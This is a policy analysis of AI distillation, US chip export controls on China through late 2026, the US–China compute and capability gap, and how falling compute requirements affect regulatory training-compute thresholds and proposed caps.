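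A student model can outperform its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized model, Sonnet, was for a time better than its larger model, Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good distillation from Opus. A student can learn from several teachers, and it can improve through reinforcement learning after distillation. A teacher that grades the student's attempts may also help the student surpass it, since checking an answer is often easier than finding one.

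Overtaking the leading company is harder, because the leader is training a successor with more compute while the follower is still learning from the current model. The follower has to wait for access to a new model, collect its answers, and finish its own training, which Epoch AI supposes might take three months. Once the follower has the best model in some field, it has no stronger model to learn from there, so further progress depends on its own research and chips. Distillation can still bring a follower close enough that one good invention could put it in the lead.

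### What restrictions can change

Companies have tried to make their models harder to learn from. OpenAI and Google hide their models' full reasoning and show only the answers or a summary. Anthropic has added systems that detect distillation, tightened checks on some kinds of account, and begun work to make Claude's outputs less useful for training competing models without making them worse for customers. It also shares information about distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities.

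When a developer hides its model's reasoning, followers lose the most valuable training material but still get the answers. They can train on finished code, for example, or check their own model's attempts against the teacher's solution. They then have to use more of their own compute to discover the intermediate steps, so distillation still works but saves less compute.

Keeping a model private would work better, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. But it would also cost the company its revenue from customers, and Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will stop selling access for long. A delayed release would help a leader only while the delay lasted. Restrictions also don't affect answers that developers have already saved, and Chinese companies can learn from each other's open models, so one company's successful distillation campaign can benefit the rest.

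By December 2026, the restrictions seemed to be having some effect. TMTPost's Chinese commentary *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?") credits China's earlier progress to engineering and distillation. It lists narrowing access to American models, along with limited computing power, among China's current problems, and concludes that China needs to build its own research system that doesn't depend on outside models.

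The gap could then also widen because leading companies can use their best models for their own research before anyone outside has access to them. A follower restricted to older public models would distill from a weaker model than the one its competitor uses, and would need its own chips to run equally capable AI systems for research.

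## China under chip controls, 2022 to 2026

Chinese companies have developed AI under American chip controls since October 2022. Their record is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether software, data and other companies' models can replace chips, but it can't show how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls. Epoch AI's series on how far China's AI capabilities lag behind America's begins in 2023, after the first rule, so it has no baseline from before the controls. Washington also changed the rules several times, and Chinese companies obtained a great deal of restricted computing power despite them.

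### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency of the US Commerce Department, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. The rule covered equipment for making advanced chips, but it covered AI chips only if they combined high speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia therefore sold China the H800, which calculates as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended those sales a year after the first rule.

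Nvidia then designed the H20, which performs far fewer calculations per second. Chinese companies imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before April 2025, when BIS began to require licences for them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that these chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is roughly $82,000 per H100-equivalent. An H100 cost about $25,000 outside China at the time, so the rules had roughly tripled the price of legal compute for training. The H20 is better at running models than this comparison suggests, because it has plenty of memory. The US government lifted the H20 restriction in July 2025, and the Chinese government then restricted imports of the chip.

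In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its export rules for stronger chips. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS reviews applications to export certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them. This opened the way for sales of Nvidia's H200, which is much more capable than the H20. The conditions in the Federal Register limit a product's shipments to China to half of its shipments to US customers. However, TIME reported that Chinese customs officials initially blocked H200 imports.

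Chinese companies could legally rent chips abroad for most of this period. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) told exporters they needed licences to send advanced chips to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent chips. The release of Kimi K3 by the Chinese company Moonshot in July drew attention to this gap. In August, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* that an American agency was mapping how Chinese developers rented chips overseas.

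The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. They also need one for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company.

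Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If those chips ran as productively as the ones DeepSeek used for V3, a developer would need about five months to repeat V3's training and about 15 months to repeat V4-Pro's main run. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

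### The size of the compute gap

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States therefore has about seven times as much as China. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysia don't count toward China's share.

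Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects the ratio of compute installed in the United States to all the compute available to Chinese companies under two American policies. The ratio in 2027 would be 6 to 1 if Washington lets Chinese companies rent chips through large American cloud providers. It would be 12 to 1 if Washington strictly enforces the limits on renting and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences.

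| American policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production grows slowly | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip production succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting through American cloud companies | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

By 2030, China's own chip production will matter as much as American policy. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. This is partly because Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to an AI chip's processors. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, these would give Nvidia about a hundred times as much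 computing power.

US export decisions could still change the gap quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, American companies developed every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index from 2023 to the end of 2025, and the best Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The lag ranged from four to 14 months.

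More recently, Epoch AI finds that open models, which anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, and by 8 points on the index. The strongest open models were Chinese, so this is close to a comparison between China and the United States.

Those four months measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' present level. The followers may take longer than that to reach the leaders' present level. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), an analysis of Kimi K3, estimated that Moonshot was gaining just under 14 points a year. At that pace, gaining 8 points would take about seven months.

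Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A preliminary score on Epoch's index put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier. It was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives more weight to coding and software tool use, but it trailed a seven-month-old OpenAI model on a set of difficult mathematics problems. A projection by scaling01 had Moonshot matching Anthropic's Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after that model's release.

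Comparisons by score vary even more. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, a record low, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year (*China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026). In October, China Daily put it at around 3 percent (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). The leading American companies then released several models. By 8 December, according to Huxiu, the best Chinese model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 18 points behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 (*中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？*, 2026, "Chinese models have all dropped out of the top 10. Has the AI gap between China and the US widened again?"). The gap had been 4 points in January.

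Part of that change comes from the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 to 18 points in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. The lag will look shorter if it is measured just after a Chinese release than just after an American one.

Comparing release dates also understates the American lead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 thinks American companies test their models for longer and were holding back their best ones.

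### What DeepSeek-V3 and R1 saved

In late 2024 and early 2025, DeepSeek-V3 and R1, the reasoning model built on it, persuaded many people that chip controls didn't work. According to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, they argued that DeepSeek had produced a model comparable to OpenAI's o1 with a fraction of the compute, so competing at the frontier didn't require huge numbers of advanced chips.

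DeepSeek's V3 took one-eleventh of the GPU-hours to train that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did, mostly because of V3's mixture-of-experts design. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, 11 times as many as V3 uses. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama and 14.8 trillion for V3. DeepSeek's other improvements in architecture and data helped V3 match Llama's performance with much less computation per token.

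DeepSeek's engineers also had to overcome the H800's slow connections, a particular handicap for a mixture of experts, which constantly sends data between chips. They limited each token to four servers and scheduled communication to overlap with calculation. They also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chips can process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used. These workarounds, prompted by the control, brought the H800 roughly level with the unrestricted H100. Each chip averaged about 330 trillion operations a second for V3, compared with about 340 trillion for Llama on H100s.

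DeepSeek's compressed form of attention mainly makes models cheaper to run. DeepSeek reported that V2, the first model to use this method, needed 93 percent less memory for data about earlier tokens than the company's previous large model.

The widely reported $5.6 million cost of training DeepSeek's V3 model is for 2.8 million GPU-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training of V3, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. At $25,000 each, the cluster's 2,048 chips would have cost about $51 million. One estimate is that experiments took about 90 percent of OpenAI's research compute. If the share was the same at DeepSeek, the compute behind V3 would have cost about $56 million at the same rent.

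Whether V3 and R1 were more efficient than the general trend would predict depends on the comparison. These are Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its index scores from the end of 2025:

| Model | Release of the tested version | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 130.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
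| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 141.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (updated) | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 136.5 |
| Grok 3 | April 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |

The updated V3 scored higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had nine months earlier, with an eighth of the compute. If the compute needed for a capability falls 2.7-fold a year, the expected saving over nine months is 2.1-fold, and at 10-fold a year it is 5.6-fold. V3's eightfold saving exceeds both, though it does not exceed what the 50-fold upper end of Anson Ho's range would predict. Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet speculative, and if the true figure is half that estimate, V3 falls below the faster trend. V3 also used a sixth of the compute of GPT-4, which came out two years earlier. That is a reduction of only 2.5-fold a year, although V3 also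 scored almost 11 points higher.

R1 used about one ninetieth of the compute of xAI's Grok 3 and scored about the same. The gap reflects Grok 3's inefficiency as much as R1's efficiency, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Grok 3 with a tenth of its compute. OpenAI, which had plenty of chips, matched R1's score in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, using only slightly more compute than R1. DeepSeek reached this level of efficiency early, but developers did not need a chip shortage to reach it.

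### Later models used more compute

DeepSeek used about three times as much compute for V4-Pro's main training run as for V3's, which suggests that scarcity had not pushed it onto a path that needed few chips. It kept improving its software, as the smaller V4-Flash shows, but relied on additional compute for its strongest model.

Moonshot also used more training compute. Epoch AI estimates 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, and 5.8 × 10^24 for K2.5, released in January 2026. The training compute for K3 isn't public, but K3 is far larger than any earlier open model. K3 comes close to the best American models, but given its size, this is weak evidence that better software replaced chips. Moonshot may just as well have rented more chips.

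### Where the compute came from

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines court cases and news reports about chips that left legitimate supply chains with journalists' figures for the number of dealers in China and the size of their sales. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected.

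The central estimate is that smuggled chips provide about a third of all the compute in China. This implies a total of roughly 1.9 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1.2 million came from legal imports and Chinese factories. Smuggling therefore raised China's supply by about half and left the compute gap much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the figure higher, at more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips. If all were H100s, that would be about 1.2 million chips, and newer chips would provide more computing power for the same electricity. They note that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China. Countries' trade records often disagree, and some of the servers have no AI chips, but the average price of servers arriving through Malaysia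 and Indonesia suggests that many do.

Smuggled chips cost more than legal ones, and one broker arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 each, about twice the normal price. At that price, the controls worked like a tax of about 100 percent for buyers who could find a dealer, and a company could respond by spending more instead of finding a substitute for the chips.

Nobody has a comparable estimate for the chips China rents through the cloud. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* notes that cloud companies don't share how much they rent out with the public, or apparently with the American government. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate also leaves out rented chips.

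Stockpiles also delayed the effect of the rules. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023, so V3 was a test of the weaker first rule. The stricter second rule could have its full effect only as those chips aged and American companies moved to newer ones.

Chinese chips have played a smaller part so far. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counts only two models developed exclusively in China that used Chinese chips for training. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes this to unreliable, poorly documented software as well as the chips themselves. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Huawei chips delayed training of the model DeepSeek was preparing after R1, and most DeepSeek output still came from Western hardware.

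Distillation also gave Chinese developers an indirect benefit from American chips.

### November 2026: the routes narrow

The United States and its AI companies acted against smuggling, renting and distillation at about the same time. American officials had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company, on suspicion of supplying restricted computing power to Chinese customers. On 23 November, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on its trade blacklist. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned amid a scandal on 12 November, but he was back in the job by early December. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026) links the scandal to his efforts to keep selling to China.

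Suppliers reacted before most of the new rule's deadlines. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips, and that banks had suspended related loans.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but had not done so by late that month. A person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on renting could push the release into 2027.

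Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it completely loses access to computing power overseas. Ahmed (2026) reports that the Chinese lag may reach nine months, in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

The November rule can't have caused the wider gap on the Artificial Analysis index in early December. Developers had trained the indexed models before the rule took effect, and existing data centres could still serve Chinese customers while they applied for licences. Distillation safeguards had been in place for longer and may have contributed. The first models developed mainly under the new restrictions will probably appear in 2027.

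### Does scarcity breed efficiency?

Opponents of the controls argue that Chinese companies learn to do more with less compute when chips are scarce. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* uses R1 as its example, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* cites DeepSeek as a sign that technical adaptation can offset limits on compute. Huang and others also argue that tighter controls speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, while sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American ones. Nvidia would profit from those sales.

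DeepSeek's workaround for the slow connections between H800 chips is the best evidence for the argument that chip controls push Chinese developers to use compute more efficiently, because the controls caused the slow connections. But Mertens and colleagues estimate that Microsoft, which was not short of chips, used compute far more efficiently than DeepSeek. CNAS (2025) adds that a country with more compute can run more of the experiments that lead to efficient methods.

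In November 2026, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company said that a new design let it perform like a model three or four times the size. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08 per task, while GPT-6.2 Sol, a cheaper OpenAI model, scores 57 and costs $1.01. The cost per task depends on prices and on how much text each model writes, so it doesn't measure the design alone. Low cost used to be the main attraction of Chinese models, but Huxiu reports that they have nearly lost this advantage.

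Rhodium's scenarios can be used to estimate how much it would matter if strict enforcement pushed China towards self-reliance. If Chinese chip production would grow slowly under a lenient policy and succeed only because strict enforcement forced China to invest, the gap in 2030 is 5-fold under either policy. Strict enforcement would give the United States a larger lead until then, but would leave China with a chip industry that American rules could no longer reach. If China would have built that industry anyway, the gap is 5-fold under strict enforcement and 3-fold under a lenient policy. Beijing's own restrictions on the H20 and its initial block on the H200 suggest that it wants self-reliance even when American chips are available.

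Supporters of the controls care most about how the lead will be used. Anthropic told the American government in 2025 that American dominance in AI depended on the country's compute advantage. By late 2026, as Rhodium Group describes the debate, Anthropic and its allies were arguing that AI would soon do much of the work of building better AI, so the United States had limited time to use its chips to secure a decisive lead. They also argued that it could slow its own development for safety only if China slowed down too. Huang and others see AI's role in research as a normal step in the technology's development. Like Huang, Anthropic has a commercial interest in the debate, because it competes with the Chinese companies that the controls restrict.

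Feith, who testified to Congress in June 2026 in favour of controls, expects compute to decide the contest because it determines how many experiments a country can run, how many systems it can deploy and how large its models can be. If AI systems do most of the research, a country with 12 times as many chips can run about 12 times as many equally capable AI researchers. A lag of a few months between the best models would not measure that difference.

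### What a short lag implies about substitution

China's seven-month lag despite a sevenfold compute gap could reflect very rapid software progress, or fairly slow progress and a lot of help from American models, so it does not show that software has made up for most of the missing chips. Under the delay formula for followers, software alone would have to reduce the compute needed for a capability 28-fold a year to produce that lag, which is faster than most estimates. If distillation gave Chinese developers a fourfold gain, however, the remaining gap would be 1.75-fold, and software progress of only 2.6-fold a year would be enough.

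The national compute gap is also a poor guide to the gap between individual training runs. At the speed DeepSeek achieved with V3, V4-Pro's main run would occupy about 3,800 chips for 90 days, or 0.2 percent of the compute Epoch AI's estimates imply for China at the end of 2025. China had enough chips for far larger runs, but they were spread among many companies, which also needed them for experiments and serving users. A government or company that concentrated chips on one project could produce a leading model while the rest of the industry remained short of them.

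Chinese developers have stayed within 14 months of the frontier, and usually much closer, although China has only roughly a seventh of the United States' compute. But they could learn from American models and keep adding chips, so we can't tell from this record how they would do with a fixed supply of chips and no stronger models to learn from.

The November measures may bring the experiment closer to those conditions. If strict enforcement doubled the compute gap and changed nothing else, the lag would grow, according to the formula, by about four months if software progress is 10-fold a year and about eight months if it is threefold. A smaller increase by late 2027 would suggest that Chinese developers had found other substitutes or that the chips were still reaching them.

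## Compute thresholds and caps when the compute needed keeps falling

Export controls target particular countries, while compute thresholds and caps apply to anyone whose training run exceeds a set number of operations. If developers need less compute each year for the same result, they can train increasingly capable models without exceeding a fixed limit. A rule meant to find the world's most capable models can still work after a good deal of software progress, but a rule meant to keep one dangerous capability rare will fail as more developers can reach that capability below the limit.

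### A lasting lead and a falling barrier

The access effect makes a given level of performance cheaper to reach, and the performance effect raises the performance a given budget can achieve. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) described both effects for training data. Pilz and colleagues adapted them and apply them to large developers that push the frontier forward, secondary developers such as companies with limited budgets, and small developers such as academic groups.

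Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. A leading company can use 10^27 FLOP on a model, a mid-sized company 10^25 and a university group 10^23. These amounts stay constant, all three get every new method immediately, and the compute needed falls to a third of its previous level each year.

| Time from now | Compute needed for the capability | Who can train it | Leader's effective compute |
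|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | the leader | 10^27 |
| 4.2 years | 10^25 | the leader and the mid-sized company | 10^29 |
| 8.4 years | 10^23 | all three | 10^31 |

If the compute needed fell tenfold a year, the mid-sized company would reach the capability in two years and the university group in four.

The leader has 100 times the mid-sized company's effective compute throughout. With the refitted Chinchilla exponents, the mid-sized company's reducible loss therefore stays 2.3 times as high as the leader's. But both losses fall, so the difference between them shrinks by more than half every 4.2 years. Pilz and colleagues note that diminishing returns can work like a performance ceiling and erode the leader's advantage. The exceptions are fields where models compete directly, such as algorithmic trading, because a tiny advantage can still be enough to win.

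Leading developers also raise their budgets and keep their methods secret, which can widen their lead. OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Secrecy delays the university group, but the leader's bigger budget doesn't stop the group from reaching the capability.

Some dangerous capabilities may never have needed a large training run. Training AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein program, took about 10^20 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. Pilz and colleagues warn that similar tools could be important in developing biological weapons.

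### The thresholds now in law

The EU has the lowest general threshold in force. Under the EU AI Act, as worded in July 2026 (European Commission, *Article 51*), regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total. Such a model counts as posing systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Commission can also put a model in this category because of its capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute.

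These rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its global turnover or €15 million.

American states use a threshold ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's law, which defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each one they release and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

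The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition and revenue test, and takes effect in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's bill also uses the 10^26 threshold. Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

None of the three state thresholds limits how large a model a developer may train. New York's original law would have banned large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that legislators removed this ban in March 2026. The main thing a developer below a threshold avoids is therefore scrutiny.

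### How capable models end up below the line

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, twice the European threshold. Two years later, the updated DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index with a third of that threshold. The compute needed can fall much faster. In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, well above California's threshold. Less than six months later, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored slightly higher than Grok 3 with about half of the European threshold. This case is unusual because Grok 3 was an inefficient model.

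The rule of thumb puts DeepSeek-V4-Pro's main training run at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3 percent below the European threshold. The European count also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data, so V4-Pro probably exceeds the threshold. The model would need about ten times as much compute to count as a frontier model in California.

Suppose regulators set a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to catch a certain level of capability. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, a developer can reach that level after three years with 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, only slightly more than was used to train GPT-3 in 2020. If it falls tenfold a year, 10^22 FLOP is enough after the same three years. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed for V3, that much computing costs about $17,000.

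The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. A regulator has to raise the threshold over time to cover only the leading models, but lower it to keep covering models with a fixed capability. Even at the slower rate of software progress, the two thresholds would differ by a factor of more than 3,000 after three years.

A fixed compute threshold becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months. As the largest training runs keep growing, many of those models will fall far behind the frontier but remain above the threshold. Meanwhile, some models below it will be able to do things that only frontier models can do now.

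Legislators expected that the thresholds would need revising. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend them when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions better algorithms as a possible reason. It doesn't specify whether the Commission should raise the thresholds as frontier models use more compute or lower them as a given capability needs less. According to Bertuzzi, experts and EU governments had urged an update by April 2026, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July text still sets the threshold at 10^25.

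California's law leans towards raising its compute threshold over time. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition so that it covers models "at the frontier". The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further laws, but it chose to put off dealing with this diffusion of capabilities.

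### Compute that the thresholds miss

Developers can also get more capability from the same amount of compute by using it differently. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of a Google DeepMind policy newsletter, notes that pre-training made up 90 to 99 percent of training compute when the EU drafted its law. Since then, developers have put much more compute into reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through problems step by step.

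OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 probably share a pre-trained model, and o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as pre-training. That training and longer reasoning on each question raised the score on the GPQA Diamond science test from 48 to 77 percent, and the score on hard mathematics problems from 50 to 95 percent. Epoch AI thinks the same compute would have achieved almost nothing if OpenAI had used it for more pre-training. These compute figures are outside estimates, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows the same pattern. Reinforcement learning that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training raised its score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 71 percent.

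Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimate that reasoning methods are worth about a tenfold increase in training compute, the same as the gap between the European and American thresholds. If a developer pre-trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and uses a tenth as much for reasoning training, the total is 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold. By their estimate, on tasks that reward reasoning, the model would perform like one trained with 9 × 10^26 FLOP without reasoning methods. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues found that some other improvements made after pre-training gave gains of this size or more, though the gains varied widely from test to test.

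This gap may narrow. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that reasoning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. California counts reinforcement learning compute toward its threshold, so that compute will then push more models over it. However, a simple sum would still count every operation equally, regardless of how useful it is.

Letting a finished model think longer, or giving it tools such as a web browser or a place to run code, can greatly improve its results without adding to the training compute that thresholds count. *Beyond Training* (2026), a review of how governments might regulate the use of compute after training, found that no existing threshold regime attaches any duty to that compute. A developer can therefore use longer thinking to get around a training threshold. It helps a developer under an export control much less, because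 it needs chips every time someone uses the model.

The compute used in distillation is harder to count. A full account would include the compute used to train the student, to train the teacher and to generate the teacher's answers, but regulators usually count only the student's run. New York tried to close this gap. Its original act also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Legislators deleted the clause in the March amendments.

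The clause's $5 million limit would have covered few cases anyway. At the rental price DeepSeek assumed, $5 million buys about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason with R1's answers took 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP, which would cost about $1,300. Even training a model the size of V4-Pro on 400 billion tokens of another model's answers would cost only about $200,000 in compute. To cover such cases, a clause would need a far lower limit or none, and regulators would have to find out which model's answers a developer had used.

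Regulators have trouble verifying even a simple count of training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the EU and the other jurisdictions it examines rely on the compute figures developers report. None has an independent technical way to check these figures, or to find out whether a developer has avoided the threshold by distilling a model or splitting a training run into parts.

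### Thresholds as a first filter

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes fast. She expected that the thresholds governments had adopted would not reduce risk.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended thresholds the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. They consider training compute currently the best metric for choosing which models to examine more closely, but they would not use it to decide what safety measures a model needs. The Institute for Law and AI takes a similar position in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which calls a threshold "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny" and says regulators need a way to update it. Developers can estimate training compute, but not a model's abilities, before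 training starts, and a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds that supervising frontier training runs is a small job, because only a few companies can carry them out and each does so only once or twice a year. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which shaped California's law, accepts that thresholds are imperfect because most risks increase gradually while a threshold is a sharp line. It treats thresholds as a compromise between what regulators care about and what they can measure.

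Hooker's criticism is strongest against a threshold that regulators never revise or that they treat as a measure of danger. The defence of thresholds depends on regulators revising them, which the EU has not yet done. If a threshold is revised and used only as a filter, it should keep catching most of the leading models, since Epoch AI expects new capabilities to keep appearing among the developers that spend most on compute. There are exceptions even among leading models, such as GPT-5, which did better than GPT-4.5 with less training compute. The filter gets worse every year at catching models behind the frontier, because they benefit most from published methods and distillation.

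### Why a cap might need limits on research

Some researchers want governments to go further and forbid large training runs everywhere. In November 2025, MIRI published a draft international agreement that would do this. States would ban training above a set amount of compute, gather all but the smallest clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, and let other states check that they comply. People could keep using existing models. *The Closing Window* examines what could make such an agreement unworkable.

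*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares the numbers in several proposals. MIRI's draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23, and regulates training from 10^22 and clusters from 16 H100 chips. V4-Pro's main run used nearly ten times the 10^24 limit. Three other proposals set their bans at 10^25 or 10^27. The highest ban is a thousand times MIRI's, but if software progress cut the compute needed tenfold a year, it would offset that difference in three years.

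Suppose a catastrophically dangerous model would take 10^27 FLOP to train with today's methods. The largest legal run under MIRI's draft would use 1/1,000 of that. A hidden cluster of 16 H100s, running at the speed DeepSeek achieved for V3, could carry out about 1.7 × 10^23 operations in a year, or about 1/6,000 of the compute needed. The table shows how long the compute needed would take to fall to each level.

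| Annual fall in the compute needed | To the legal limit of 10^24 FLOP | To one year's work on 16 hidden H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 6.3 years | 7.9 years |
| 10-fold | 3 years | 3.8 years |
| 60-fold | 1.7 years | 2.1 years |

Lowering the cap adds little time. If progress is tenfold a year, lowering the cap from 10^24 to 10^23 would add one year, while slowing progress to threefold a year would add more than three. For this reason, MIRI's draft also restricts research that makes general-purpose AI more capable and research on distributed training, which lets developers train one model across many separate clusters. *The Closing Window* argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to hold back AI for more than a few months.

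A cap would have to work before anyone built a dangerous model, because training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The developer also makes many copies during training and has no reliable way to prove to another state that it has deleted them all.

The table assumes that software will keep improving at its present pace, but a cap would slow that improvement. Forethought expects a cap to make limits on research less necessary, because algorithms that depend on scale would lose much of their value. Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*, doubts that caps alone would slow progress much, because many past inventions needed only small experiments.

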